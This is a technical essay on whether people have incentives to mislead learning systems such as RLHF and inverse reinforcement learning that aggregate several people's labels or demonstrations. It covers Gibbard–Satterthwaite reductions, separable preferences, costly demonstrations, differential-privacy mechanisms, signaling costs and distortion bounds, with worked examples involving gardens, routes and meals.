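The proof turns a voting problem into a labelling problem. Each alternative becomes a possible output with its own feature, so a labeller's weights can give each output any value. A voter's ranking becomes a weight of 1 on her favourite, slightly less than 1 on her second choice, and tiny weights in descending order on the rest. Any RLHF method then defines a voting rule, which converts the rankings into weights, generates labels from those weights, runs the method on the labels and elects the output it chooses. If no labeller can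 gain by lying under the method, then no voter can gain by lying under the voting rule.

For a deterministic method, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem now leaves two possibilities. If the method only ever chooses between two outputs, everyone can agree on a favourite and a second choice that are both outside the pair, so the group gets almost nothing. If the method has a dictator, everyone else can rank her favourite last. Her favourite is then worth a total of 1, while an output that she ranks second and everyone else ranks first is worth nearly k.

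A more symmetrical example shows why choosing the dictator at random is no better. Suppose ten people each value a different favourite at 1, a shared second choice at 0.99, and everything else at roughly 0. Any dictator's favourite gives the group an average value of about 0.1, while the shared choice would give it 0.99. Under a random dictatorship, each person has a one in ten chance of getting their favourite, so all ten would rather have the shared choice for certain.

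Kleine Buening and colleagues use an example of this form to extend their bound to randomized methods. This matters because labels are noisy, so the output of almost any RLHF method is partly random. Their proof adds many alternatives, so that a duple rule has little chance of including the shared one. But they treat every strategyproof rule as a mixture of dictatorships and duple rules, while Gibbard's theorem allows unilateral rules in place of dictatorships. A unilateral rule can do much better here. If the method draws one of the ten rankings at random and tosses a coin between its top two options, nobody gains by lying, the shared option wins half the time, and the average is about 0.55.

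The bound holds again in a harder example, where each person has 99 near-favourites of her own, all slightly ahead of a shared option that everyone ranks hundredth. A strategyproof rule that uses only one ranking may favour particular options, but averaged over all the ways of assigning options to places, it cannot give a lower place a better chance than a higher one. The hundredth place therefore wins at most one time in a hundred on average. Under at least one assignment, the shared option wins no more often than that, and the group's average is at most about 0.11. The example needs 991 options, which is a lot for a ballot, but a robot that makes 40 moves has far more possible sequences to choose from.

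If k people have rewards that are never negative and each person's favourite is worth 1, a dictatorship achieves at least 1/k of the best possible welfare, because the dictator alone contributes 1 and the total cannot exceed k. Without such a common scale, it can do far worse. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the worst-case distortion of a random dictatorship is unbounded when reported preferences are linear in features. They find much smaller losses in four datasets of real choices, where the extreme pattern used in the proof does not occur.

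The reduction doesn't require the messages to be labels. At β = 0 it also works for demonstrations, provided that people's rewards can rank the possible trajectories in any order.

### Rewards that add up over steps

In many tasks they cannot. Suppose a robot looks after a shared garden in two steps. It first waters either the roses or the tomatoes, then sweeps either the path or the patio. The first choice does not affect the second, and each person's total reward is the sum of her rewards from the two steps.

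The four trajectories can be ranked in 24 ways without ties, but additive rewards can produce only eight of these rankings. A person's favourite can be any of the four, but her least favourite must then differ from it at both steps. The remaining two can come in either order. Under additive rewards, for example, nobody can rank roses with a path first and tomatoes with a patio second.

Suppose an odd number of people, at least three, each demonstrate the whole task, and the robot copies the majority at each step. A person's choice of what to water affects only what the robot waters. If the others are evenly split, the robot copies her choice, so she does best by showing what she prefers. Otherwise her choice changes nothing. The same is true of sweeping. Honest demonstration is therefore a dominant strategy even at β = 0. The rule has no dictator, and all four trajectories are possible outcomes.

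This does not contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because the theorem allows for rankings that additive rewards exclude. For example, a person whose first choice was roses with the path and whose second was tomatoes with the patio would have no dominant demonstration, since which plants she should water would depend on the result of the vote on sweeping.

Economists have long known about this exception. Barberà, Sonnenschein and Zhou (1991), in *Voting by Committees*, studied voters who choose a subset of K objects and have separable preferences, which means that whether a voter wants an object does not depend on which others the group chooses. They proved that if every subset must be a possible result, the strategyproof rules are exactly the ones they call voting by committees. Under these rules, each object has its own list of winning coalitions, and the group chooses the object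 if its supporters form one of them. Adding supporters to a winning coalition never makes it lose. The garden rule is the case where the objects are "sweep the path" and "water the roses" and every majority is a winning coalition. A designer could instead require unanimity for one step, or give different people the final say over different steps.

Wojtowicz and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reported preferences that are linear in features. They show that separate votes on separate questions are strategyproof, as random dictatorship is. The theorems that leave only random dictatorship assume a richer set of preferences.

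The garden may fall outside Fickinger and colleagues' theorem, which covers only "versatile" trajectories. A trajectory is versatile if it is a dominant choice for a whole region of utilities, not just for exact coincidences such as ties. Additive utilities are a kind of coincidence because they satisfy an exact equation. The value of roses and path plus the value of tomatoes and patio must equal the value of roses and patio plus the value of tomatoes and path.

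But the garden's trajectories are versatile. Suppose someone values roses and path at 4, roses and patio at 3, tomatoes and path at 1, and tomatoes and patio at 0. If each number changes by less than a half, she still prefers the roses whichever area the robot sweeps, and the path whichever plants it waters. So her honest demonstration remains dominant throughout that region, and the same argument works for the other three trajectories.

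The difference lies in the word "straightforward", which for Gibbard requires a dominant strategy for every possible utility function over outcomes. Fickinger and colleagues give their demonstrators rewards for individual states and actions, which add up along a trajectory. If their theorem is about all utilities over whole trajectories, it follows from Gibbard's but does not cover the garden example. If it is about the rewards in their own model, the garden is a counterexample. They decline to restrict people's preferences because, they say, real reward functions vary in structure and can have many peaks, but requiring rewards to add up is already a restriction of a different kind.

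How much the restriction helps depends on the map. Suppose a driver's first turn leads to one of two junctions, and each junction offers two roads. Each of the four final turns is then a different pair of state and action with its own reward, so people can rank the four routes in any order and the theorem applies in full. On the grid of 30 squares from the earlier experiments, a reward function for states and moves consists of 120 numbers, far too few to put some 10²⁴ sequences of moves in every possible order. But restricting preferences does not always avoid the theorem's conclusion. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a result in which only random dictatorships remain even though everyone's preferences have a single peak.

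Escaping the theorem doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Suppose three people share a robot that can do one chore for each of them. Each person gets 3 points if the robot does her chore, and 1 point for each of the others' chores it skips. Two of the three want any given chore skipped, so if they decide each chore by majority vote, the robot does nothing and everyone gets 2 points, even though everyone would get 3 if it did all three chores.

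### Which assumptions can a designer relax?

The assumption that fails in the garden is that people can have any preferences over the outcomes. It also fails when each person has one ideal amount of something and likes outcomes less the further they are from that amount, as with the thermostat and the lawn.

The theorems also assume that the learner cannot charge people. If it can, an outcome consists of a policy and a bill for each person. Everyone prefers a smaller bill to a larger one for the same policy, which rules out many rankings of outcomes. Fickinger and colleagues do not consider money transfers between the demonstrators and the system.

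The theorems' assumption that a message affects its sender only through the outcome is the one that fits demonstrations least. When β is above zero, the motorway driver who wants the hill road to win has to weigh that outcome against the nuisance of driving the hill road herself.

Exact dominance is also a strict standard, because a rule fails it if one person in one situation could gain even a trivial amount by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues define a looser standard, ε-strategyproofness, under which nobody can gain more than ε by misreporting, whatever the others do. For example, averaging the watering times of a thousand neighbours fails the exact standard but meets the looser one for a small ε if the tap limits how far each neighbour can exaggerate. A designer could also settle for honesty as a Bayes–Nash equilibrium.

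Computational difficulty is weak protection against manipulation. The theorems guarantee only that a profitable lie exists in some situation, so finding it might take too long, but the least-squares solver described earlier overcomes this difficulty for feature matching. Another rule might be harder to manipulate, but proofs of hardness usually concern the worst cases, and a demonstrator only has to solve her own. She also doesn't need the best lie, only one that beats honesty. The motorway driver found hers by noticing that her favourite route was going to lose.

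## Does honesty pay when demonstrations have consequences of their own?

Suppose the motorway driver values a trip on the motorway at 3, on the hill road at 2 and on the coast road at 0. If she demonstrates the hill road, the learner takes it instead of the coast road, and she gains 2. Her own trip is then worth 1 less to her, which is a loss of β after weighting, so she benefits from lying only if β is below 2.

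Fickinger and colleagues rely on this loss in their collegial mechanisms, so Gibbard's theorem does not cover those mechanisms. The researchers work out how large β has to be for nobody to gain by lying.

### How large the demonstration weight has to be

Suppose a task has a single step and every reward is a whole number from 0 to M. A demonstrator who chooses anything other than a favourite action loses at least 1, or β after weighting. Under any rule g, the learner's action is worth between 0 and M to her, so she can gain at most M by misleading the learner. If β > M, she therefore never benefits from lying.

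Whole-number rewards matter here only because they guarantee a minimum loss. For other rewards, Fickinger and colleagues define γ as the smallest gap between any demonstrator's highest reward and her next lower value. A demonstrator who misleads then loses at least βγ, and the condition becomes β > M/γ. If M is 1 and one demonstrator's favourite is only 0.01 better than her next choice, β has to exceed 100.

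The result is useful mainly because it holds for every rule g. A designer whose demonstrators put this much weight on their own actions can choose g for its effect on welfare and ignore incentives.

Fickinger and colleagues state both bounds for tasks of any length, but the argument above covers only one step. Over T steps the rewards add up, so the learner's trajectory can be worth as much as TM, while a misleading demonstration may still give up only one unit of reward. The same argument then requires β > TM. With M = 1, T = 10 and β = 2, the published condition holds, yet a demonstrator who gives up one unit loses only 2 and could gain as much as 10.

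Even under an ordinary vote, a demonstrator can do better by not showing her best route. Suppose three drivers each demonstrate a ten-step route, and the learner copies the most common one, breaking ties alphabetically. One driver collects 10 on the motorway, 9 on the hill road and 0 on the coast road, and her total counts her own demonstration twice and the learner's route once. Of the other two drivers, one demonstrates the hill road and one the coast road. If she demonstrates the motorway, all three routes tie, the learner copies the coast road, and her total is 2 × 10 + 0 = 20. If she demonstrates the hill road, the learner copies it and her total is 2 × 9 + 9 = 27. But if both of the others had demonstrated the motorway, she would have done best to demonstrate it too. She therefore has no dominant demonstration, even though β is twice M.

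Averaging rewards over the steps does not improve the bound. The learner's trajectory then has a value of at most M, but one bad step lowers the average by only 1/T, so the threshold is again TM.

Rewards that are not whole numbers create another difficulty, because γ is based on single rewards while the demonstrator compares totals. Suppose every route starts with a step worth 1 and then offers a choice between 0.5 and 0.49. Then γ is 0.5, but the wrong choice lowers the total by only 0.01. The argument needs the gap Δ between the best total and the next-best, which gives β > TM/Δ.

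Chance can make the expected loss tiny even when rewards are whole numbers. Suppose a driver who takes a detour loses 1 unit of reward if a level crossing is closed and nothing otherwise. If the crossing is closed one time in a hundred, her expected loss is 0.01, and the threshold rises to 100TM.

Ties are a problem at any β, but a harmless one. A driver who likes the motorway and the hill road equally, and dislikes the coast road, should demonstrate whichever favourite has more support, so strictly she has no dominant demonstration. But both choices are honest, and in their earlier paper Fickinger and colleagues count a person as truthful whenever she picks one of her best options.

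### More demonstrations

The earlier paper also shows how a designer could raise the demonstration weight by having people demonstrate many times. Several people take turns operating a robot by remote control. Each person chooses an action n times and receives that action's reward each time. The robot then counts each person's most frequent action as one vote and performs the winning action once.

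To change the favourite that the robot records for her, an operator has to choose actions other than her true favourite in at least half of her n demonstrations. If each of these choices lowers her payoff by at least d, she loses at least nd/2. If no action is worth more than C, she cannot gain more than C from the change. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy when n > 2C/d. For C = 1 and d = 0.1, that means more than 20 demonstrations from each person.

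The robot in this result acts only once. If it repeated its chosen action K times, the possible gain would be K times as large, and each operator would have to give K times as many demonstrations. The robot would still need over 20 demonstrations from every operator for each action, so it would save little work.

### How much a smaller weight helps

The bounds give the β needed to rule out every profitable lie. A smaller β can still rule out many of them, and Fickinger and colleagues work out how many in a vote with three voters and three options. The option with the most votes wins, and ties are broken at random. Each voter's values for the options are at least zero and add up to 1, with u₁ for her favourite, u₂ for her second choice and u₃ for her last.

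At β = 0, she can gain by lying only when the other two voters split between her second and last choices. An honest vote then produces a three-way tie, which gives her (u₁ + u₂ + u₃)/3 = 1/3 on average. If she votes for her second choice instead, it wins and she gets u₂, so she gains by lying when u₂ > 1/3.

The ways to divide one unit of value among three options form a triangle. A demonstrator can gain by lying when two of the options are each worth more than 1/3. For each pair of options, the points that meet this condition form a smaller triangle with sides a third as long, which covers 1/9 of the area. There are three pairs, so lying can help for 1/3 of all possible preferences.

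If she instead votes by demonstrating and β = 1, she loses u₁ − u₂ by demonstrating her second choice, so lying benefits her only if u₂ − 1/3 > u₁ − u₂, or 2u₂ − u₁ > 1/3. Among voters whose last choice is worth nothing to them, lying used to benefit those whose favourite was worth between 1/2 and 2/3. It now benefits only those whose favourite is worth between 1/2 and 5/9, a range a third as long. The whole region shrinks in the same proportion, because its remaining corner stays at the point where all three options are worth 1/3. The share of voters who benefit from lying therefore falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

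By the calculation above, voters can exploit 2/9 of preferences by announcing but not by demonstrating, and another 1/9 either way. The July 2020 version of the result mistakenly gives the first share as 1/9, and the December version gives it correctly.

The same steps for any β give a share of 1/(3 + 6β). It is about 1.6% at β = 10, and never reaches zero. A voter who values the options at 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10 would lie at β = 0 and is honest at β = 1, while one who values them at 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10 would lie in both cases. In general, lying pays only if the top two options differ by less than 1/(6β). The people who still mislead the learner at β = 10 are nearly indifferent between the option they demonstrate and their real favourite, so the learner's mistake about them is small. (These are shares of possible preferences, all treated as equally likely. Real voters may cluster anywhere in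 the triangle.)

In the later paper's grid experiment, the strategic demonstrator became honest once β exceeded about 100. This threshold is not in the same units as M or TM, because the solver weighs β times her reward against a squared distance between feature counts, which can reach the hundreds or thousands over 40 steps. It therefore doesn't show that she must care a hundred times as much about her own trajectory as about the robot's before she is honest. The result also comes from one small map with one strategic person.

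### When one demonstration governs many decisions

The main objection to collegial mechanisms is that β is likely to be tiny wherever a learner is useful, because people train a machine so that a little effort now saves them a lot later. Even in the easiest case, with one step and M = 1, the condition β > M requires a person to perform the task herself more often than the learner performs it for her, if each occasion matters equally. At a β of 0.001, as for the driver whose one trip shapes a thousand, the share of exploitable preferences in the voting example would be 33.3%, which to one decimal place is the same as if demonstrations had no consequences of their own.

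Designers can sometimes make demonstrations matter more to the demonstrator by choosing where to collect the data. Fickinger and colleagues suggest that the chatbot Tay would have behaved better if it had learned from people's work accounts. Recommendation systems are less promising, because a viewer who gives up one evening to a dull documentary may influence their recommendations for years. In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) model people who choose what to view in an initial "cold start" phase partly for its effect on later recommendations.

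The closest theorem on this problem comes from pricing. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) study a seller who offers the same buyer a price in every round and tries to learn what she is willing to pay. Like a demonstration, her choice has consequences, because if she rejects a price below her value, she misses a purchase that would have benefited her. But if she rejects such prices often enough, an ordinary learning algorithm infers that high prices don't sell and lowers them.

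One of their algorithms alternates between explore rounds, in which it tries each price, and exploit rounds, in which it charges whichever price earned the most. The buyer has no reason to lie in an exploit round, since nothing she does there affects later prices. She does have a reason to lie in explore rounds, but the more of them there are, the more good deals she has to refuse to mislead the seller. With enough explore rounds, the seller loses little if the buyer is impatient. A buyer who values each round 1% less than the one before cares about the equivalent of only 100 rounds, however long the sales continue. Amin and colleagues prove that if the buyer doesn't discount the future at all, the seller's losses grow in proportion to the number of rounds under every algorithm. *Optimal Pricing in Repeated Posted-Price Auctions* (2018) shows that a seller who discounts at the same rate as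 the buyer gains nothing by learning prices over time.

This supports the objection, with two reservations. The seller wants the buyer's money, whereas the learner's objective is a high total reward for everyone, which conflicts less with a demonstrator's interests. The buyer also faces the seller alone, so her choices determine what the seller learns, while one demonstrator among thousands has far less influence on the learner.

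The pricing work also offers a way to make lying more expensive. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020) describes a two-phase scheme in which the seller starts by drawing prices at random between 0 and 1. A lie costs the buyer little only when the price is close to her value, which is rare. If this phase lasts m rounds and she lies L times, at least half of her lies must each cost her at least L/(4m), so the total cost grows with the square of the number of lies. The same method might work for demonstrations. A driver who pretends to hate motorways loses little time on a short trip across town, but if the designer sets trips at random, she will sometimes have to give up a motorway that would have saved her an hour.

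A better reply to the objection relies on the size of the group. In *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, Nissim, Smorodinsky and Tennenholtz (2010) use a lottery to choose between two mechanisms. The one used most of the time picks an outcome at random, giving much higher probabilities to outcomes that score well according to people's reports. This mechanism is differentially private, which means that a parameter ε limits how much any one person's report can change the probability of any outcome. If utilities run from 0 to 1, nobody can gain more than 2ε by lying.

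Limited influence alone also gives people little reason to be honest, since any report then serves them almost equally well. So with a small probability q, the mechanism picks the outcome without using the reports, then holds each person to the choice that would suit her if her report were true. Their example is a government that can afford two of three retraining programmes. It usually favours the pair with the highest reported welfare. With probability q, it instead picks a pair at random and assigns each applicant to the programme in that pair that she claimed to prefer, so an applicant who lied may end up in the wrong one. If q times a liar's average loss from this is at least 2ε, honesty is a strictly dominant strategy.

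As the population grows, ε and q can both shrink. If applicants value the programmes at 1/3, 2/3 and 1, Nissim and colleagues' formulas give a q of about 2% for a million applicants, and average utility within 0.05 of the best possible. The penalty for lying also comes from the deployed system, so it grows with the number of later decisions. But this only works if people make individual choices after the collective one, which three neighbours sharing one lawn do not.

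Their results concern reported preferences, but the loss from giving a misleading demonstration could replace the lottery. Suppose a driver's values for routes run from 0 to 1 and her next-best route is 0.1 worse than her favourite. At β = 0.001, a misleading demonstration lowers her utility by 0.0001. A learner that picks routes at random, favouring those with more demonstrations, can keep her gain from misleading it below that by setting ε to 0.00005. With ten candidate routes and ten million drivers, Nissim and colleagues' guarantee means that the chosen route's share of demonstrations is on average at most about 6 percentage points below the most popular route's. With ten thousand drivers, the choice would be close to random. So this approach can work for a city even when β is tiny, but probably not for a household.

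### What costs of lying do to the revelation principle

Economists and computer scientists have also studied costly lies outside reward inference. In *Complexity of Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, Kephart and Conitzer (2015) write c(θ, θ′) for the cost to a person of type θ of passing as type θ′. A demonstration fits this model, since passing as someone else costs β times the reward the demonstrator gives up. When every cost is either zero or infinite, the model reduces to partial verification, in which some lies are free and others are impossible. For example, a customer can pretend to arrive later than she did, but not earlier. In *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, Ceppi (2018) explains that ruling out some lies can replace payments as a way to keep people honest. Fickinger and colleagues describe their cost of lying as a soft version of partial verification.

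When lying has a cost, the revelation principle can fail, so a designer who considers only honest mechanisms may miss better ones. Kephart (2017) gives an example in *The Revelation Principle for Mechanism Design with Signaling Costs*, which extends joint work with Conitzer from 2016. Pam sells crates of produce, which may be fresh, decent or rotten, and a sale is worth 20 to her. Beth wants to buy fresh and decent crates but can judge them only by how they look. Pam can use dyes and scents to make a decent crate look fresh for 10, a rotten one look decent for 10, and a rotten one look fresh for 30.

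If Beth accepts everything that looks fresh or decent, Pam spends 10 to disguise a rotten crate and sells it. If Beth accepts only what looks fresh, a rotten crate is no longer worth disguising, but Pam disguises her decent crates as fresh for 10 and still comes out 10 ahead. Beth then gets exactly the crates she wants, but only because Pam misrepresents the decent ones. No rule under which Pam disguises nothing could achieve this, since Beth would have to accept decent-looking crates, and Pam would then disguise the rotten ones.

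Kephart works out when this cannot happen. If the designer can use payments, it is enough that misreporting a as x never costs more than going through an intermediate b, so that c(a, x) ≤ c(a, b) + c(b, x). The produce example violates this condition, because making a rotten crate look fresh costs 30 directly but only 20 in two steps, with 10 for rotten to decent and 10 for decent to fresh. If the designer cannot use payments and everyone can imitate everyone else at some finite cost, ruling this out requires that all the lies available to a given person cost her the same.

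Demonstrations rarely meet either condition. A small detour usually sacrifices less reward than a large one, which is enough to break the condition without payments. The two-stage condition can fail because each person measures losses by her own rewards. Suppose β = 1 and one driver values the coast road at 10, the hill road at 9 and the motorway at 0, while another values the hill road at 2 and the other two at 1. The coast driver loses 1 by passing as the hill driver, and the hill driver loses 1 by demonstrating the motorway. But the coast driver loses 10 by demonstrating the motorway. The revelation principle may still hold for particular values and goals, but a designer cannot assume that it does.

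A weaker form of the revelation principle still holds, because, as Kephart notes, a designer can ask people for their types at no cost and then tell them which costly signal to send. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) makes a similar argument using the economist Roger Myerson's more general version of the principle. The designer still has to work out which signal each type should send, which can be very hard. According to *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021), finding an optimal mechanism without the revelation principle is NP-hard even with two outcomes, which means no known method solves every case efficiently.

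The equivalent of Beth's rule in reward inference would be a learner that grants a request only to people who accept more inconvenience to demonstrate it than a casual supporter would. This learner might separate strong wishes from weak ones better than one that takes honest demonstrations at face value. But demonstrators would waste effort, just as Pam spends half of what she earns from a decent crate on dye.

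## Do honest demonstrations say enough to weigh one person's interests against another's?

Suppose a designer has removed every reason to mislead the learner. Clara and David share a kitchen robot that can make curry, pasta or soup. Clara values the three meals at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and David values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Both demonstrate honestly, so Clara makes curry and David makes soup. Pasta would give them a total of 0.8, against 0.6 for curry or soup, but neither has a reason to make it. Fickinger and colleagues use these numbers to show that the best choice for a group can be nobody's favourite.

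The learner can't solve this by always compromising. Two people with values of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) would give the same demonstrations as Clara and David, but pasta is worthless to both of them. A rule based only on the demonstrations must treat the two pairs alike. If it picks pasta with probability p, Clara and David get at most 0.6 + 0.2p out of a possible 0.8, and the other pair gets at most 1 − p out of a possible 1. The best balance is p = 0.2, which gives each pair up to 80% of its maximum.

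### Recovering one person's reward

To learn more, the learner has to watch Clara in different circumstances, because watching her make curry again would add nothing new. If the curry paste runs out, she makes pasta, so the learner finds out her second choice. It learns more still if she faces a gamble. Suppose she can have pasta for certain, or order from an unreliable restaurant that sends curry with probability q and soup otherwise. She orders when 0.6q > 0.4, or q > 2/3. From that switching point, the learner can conclude that pasta lies two thirds of the way from her worst meal to her best.

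Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out when this approach succeeds in an MDP. They assume that an expert maximises her reward plus a bonus for varying her actions, and a known number λ sets the size of the bonus. Suppose the learner sees her policy in one environment. It can then assign any number v(s) to each state s and still find a reward function that explains the policy:

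r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that she takes action a in state s, T(s′|s, a) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, and γ is the discount factor. The terms with v add an amount in each state and subtract the discounted amount for the next one. Over a whole trajectory they cancel, except for the amount in the starting state, which her actions cannot change. Her behaviour therefore leaves 100 numbers undetermined in a task with 100 states.

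A second environment can remove nearly all of this freedom, because the same reward has to explain her behaviour in both. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test based on the rank (the number of independent equations) of a matrix built from the two sets of transition probabilities and discount factors. If the rank is one less than twice the number of states, the learner can recover the reward up to a constant added everywhere. On a simulated grid of 100 squares, changing either how often the expert's moves went astray or only her discount factor was enough.

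The test always fails if part of the state changes on its own, as the weather does. A driver can't show how much she enjoys sunshine if nothing she does affects it. But the learner often doesn't need to know this. On a grid with wind, Rolland and colleagues could never recover the reward, but four experts who faced different wind patterns gave them enough to find the best policy under any other pattern. It can also help if the learner knows the reward's features. In a model of a firm's investment decisions, the learner recovered the weights on three known features exactly, even though the firm's productivity changed on its own.

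The experts in this work all share one reward function, but Clara and David have different ones. The learner would therefore have to see each of them in more than one environment, and the test would have to succeed for each separately. Rolland and colleagues suggest that one expert whose circumstances change over time could replace several experts, so watching each person for longer might be enough.

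### When disagreement looks like incompetence

People also make mistakes, which Kim and colleagues allow for by bounding how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal. They prove that adding demonstrators can shrink the set of rewards consistent with these bounds but never enlarge it. This set can come close to the right one even if no demonstrator is near optimal, provided that the demonstrators together cover enough of the task.

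In one experiment, each simulated demonstrator crossed a 20-by-20 grid knowing how to use only one of its 20 portals. The researchers measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward. This error fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty, while a maximum-entropy baseline's error fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. They found a similar advantage when they trained a language model on demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools.

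These demonstrators also share a single goal. If the learner treated Clara and David as imperfect cooks with the same goal, it would interpret their disagreement as error. Kim and colleagues scale rewards to add up to 1, so the pair's combined reward becomes (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), under which each cook's choice scores 0.1 less than the best meal. The method rules out this reward if the designer declares that both cooks are perfect. If she declares that each may fall short by up to 0.1, the method allows it, along with many others. Among the allowed rewards, Kim and colleagues favour the one under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy. With random cooking as the baseline, this gives pasta a value of zero. Their method is meant for people who share a goal, and declaring looser bounds does not adapt it to people who disagree.

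### The missing unit

Suppose the learner has recovered each person's reward up to a constant. The constant doesn't affect which policy has the highest total, because it adds the same amount to every policy's total. (It would matter to a rule that tries to help whoever is worst off.) But the learner also has to know the scale of each person's reward. If David's values were (0, 4, 6) instead of (0, 0.4, 0.6), soup would have the highest total, yet he would demonstrate the same meal and accept the same gambles.

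In Rolland and colleagues' formula, λ sets the scale of the reward. Doubling λ and every v(s) doubles the reward but leaves the behaviour unchanged. A learner that assumes the same λ for everyone will therefore mistake consistency for strong preference. A careful driver who never misses a turn will seem to care more about her route than a careless driver who wants it just as much.

Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal social choice functions*, note that choices between gambles can roughly measure one person's utilities but give little basis for comparing them with another person's. For their worst-case results, they assume that each person's values add up to 1, which gives everyone equal weight. Fickinger and colleagues make the same assumption for the results below.

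Some assumption that puts people's interests on a common scale is necessary. Suppose each of M options is somebody's favourite. Any rule gives at least one option a probability of no more than 1/M, and the person who likes that option might value it a million times as much as anyone values anything else. Without a common scale, the worst-case distortion is therefore at least of order M, even for randomised rules.

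But no demonstration can show that the assumption is right, and a different assumption can change the decision. Suppose Clara's values were (0.9, 0.1, 0) and David's were (0, 0.5, 0.5). Curry would have the highest total, at 0.9. If the designer instead sets each person's best meal to 1 and worst to 0, another convention researchers use, Clara's values become (1, 0.11, 0) and David's become (0, 1, 1), so pasta has the highest total, at 1.11. Both conventions treat people equally in some sense, and the designer has to decide which kind of equality matters.

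### One person or several

Fickinger and colleagues study how the loss builds up over time by adapting the multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice. In each round, the robot either chooses an action itself or lets one person choose for it. It sees what the person chooses but not how much she values the result. Regret adds up, over all rounds, the difference between the best action's average reward and that of the action taken.

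If a robot is helping one person who always picks her favourite option, it can copy her and have zero regret. Helping a person who sometimes makes mistakes is not much harder. Fickinger and colleagues cite earlier work in which the robot copies that person's most common choice, and its expected regret stays finite however long the task lasts.

With several people, they prove that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds for a robot that explores first and then commits to one action, even when everyone picks honestly and without error. If the robot commits to curry, Clara and David get an average of 0.3 per round instead of 0.4, so regret reaches 100 after 1,000 rounds. If it commits to pasta, it does well for Clara and David but loses 0.5 per round with the pair who find pasta worthless. Exploring for longer doesn't help, because Clara would just keep picking curry.

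It would help if Clara made mistakes. In the model that Fickinger and colleagues use for imperfect people, the probability of picking an action is proportional to exp(b × its value), where b measures how reliably the person chooses. At b = 5, Clara would pick curry about 71% of the time and pasta about 26%. Given b and the fact that her values add up to 1, a learner could use these frequencies to recover her values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0. But as with the comparison labels in RLHF, a strategic person could pick her favourite every time to make her preference look stronger.

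### Making second choices count

Fickinger and colleagues propose a mechanism that encourages people to show more than their favourite. With N people and M actions, it works as follows:

1. In round t, each person in turn picks an action.
2. If she has not picked it before, the robot executes it, she receives her reward, and the action's score rises by 1/t. If she has picked it before, nothing happens.
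3. At the end of each round, the robot may stop and choose its final action uniformly at random. The chance of this is 1 − 2^(−1/M) per round, which adds up to one half over M rounds.
4. If the robot has not stopped after M rounds, it draws the final action with probabilities proportional to the scores.

Clara picks curry, then pasta, then soup, and David picks them in the opposite order.

| | Curry | Pasta | Soup |
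| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Points from Clara | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Points from David | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Score | 4/3 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Probability in the final draw | 4/11 | 3/11 | 4/11 |

The pair's total averages about 0.65 in the final draw and 0.67 in the uniform draw. The two draws together average 0.66, compared with 0.6 if the robot makes either person's favourite and 0.8 if it makes pasta. The robot still can't infer that pasta is best, because two people with values of (0.9, 0.1, 0) and (0, 0.1, 0.9) would pick the meals in the same orders, and for them pasta has the lowest total.

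The mechanism therefore aims for low distortion, the worst-case ratio defined earlier, instead of the best action every time. Fickinger and colleagues state that its distortion grows no faster than a constant times √(M log M). They take the method from Boutilier and colleagues.

If someone ranks an action kth, she values k − 1 others at least as highly. Her values add up to 1, so the action is worth at most 1/k to her, which is the number of points she gives it. An action's score is therefore never less than its true total value. The scores of all the actions sum to N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M), which is at most NL, where L = ln M + 1.

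If the action with the highest true total, W, scores at least N√(L/M), the final draw picks it with probability at least 1/√(ML). If it scores lower, W is also below N√(L/M), and the uniform draw gives the group N/M on average, which is more than W/√(ML). Each kind of draw happens half the time, so in both cases the group gets at least W/(2√(ML)) on average.

For 100 actions, this guarantees a distortion of at most about 47, compared with 100 for choosing uniformly at random without consulting anyone. With fewer than 15 actions, the uniform choice has the better guarantee.

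Rankings alone allow little improvement. Boutilier and colleagues prove that every rule that uses only rankings has a distortion of at least order √M. In *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022), Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues found a rule that matches this limit. They also report a proof by Bhaskar and colleagues that strategyproof rules cannot do better than order √(M log M), so requiring honesty barely changes the best worst-case guarantee. Simpler rules do much worse. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) gives a distortion of order M^1.5 for random dictatorship, and *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) gives order M² for the best rule that doesn't use chance.

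### Where the honesty comes from

The final draw alone gives Clara enough reason to be honest. Fickinger and colleagues present this mechanism as a use of consequential demonstrations, and their argument relies on people preferring rewards sooner. That preference also encourages Clara to pick her favourite meal first, as does the risk that the robot will stop early.

Suppose everyone picks every action once. Each person then contributes the same number of points, so drawing an action in proportion to its score is the same as choosing a person at random and then drawing from her list, with her kth pick weighted by 1/k. This is a mixture of unilateral rules, which Gibbard's theorem allows. Clara's picks matter only when the robot chooses her, and she then does best if her favourite has the largest weight, her second choice the next largest, and so on. The uniform draw ignores the picks. Honest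 ranking is therefore a dominant strategy even at β = 0. Ebadian and colleagues credit Bhaskar and colleagues with the same observation about Boutilier and colleagues' rule.

The mechanism as printed has a loophole because people don't have to use every action. In round 3, Clara can pick curry again instead of soup. The repeated pick scores nothing, and soup doesn't get the 1/3 of a point she would have given it. This changes the probabilities in the final draw to 0.4 for curry and 0.3 for each of the others. Her average reward from that draw rises from 0.33 to 0.36, and David's falls from 0.33 to 0.30. She loses nothing in the demonstration, since soup is worth nothing to her.

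A person can generally improve the final draw for herself by withholding points from any action she values less than the draw's average. But if that action is worth something to her, she misses its reward during the demonstration, and in a large group she gains little by withholding the points. Consequential demonstrations therefore help to limit the loophole. The designer can close it entirely by accepting only actions the person has not used yet.

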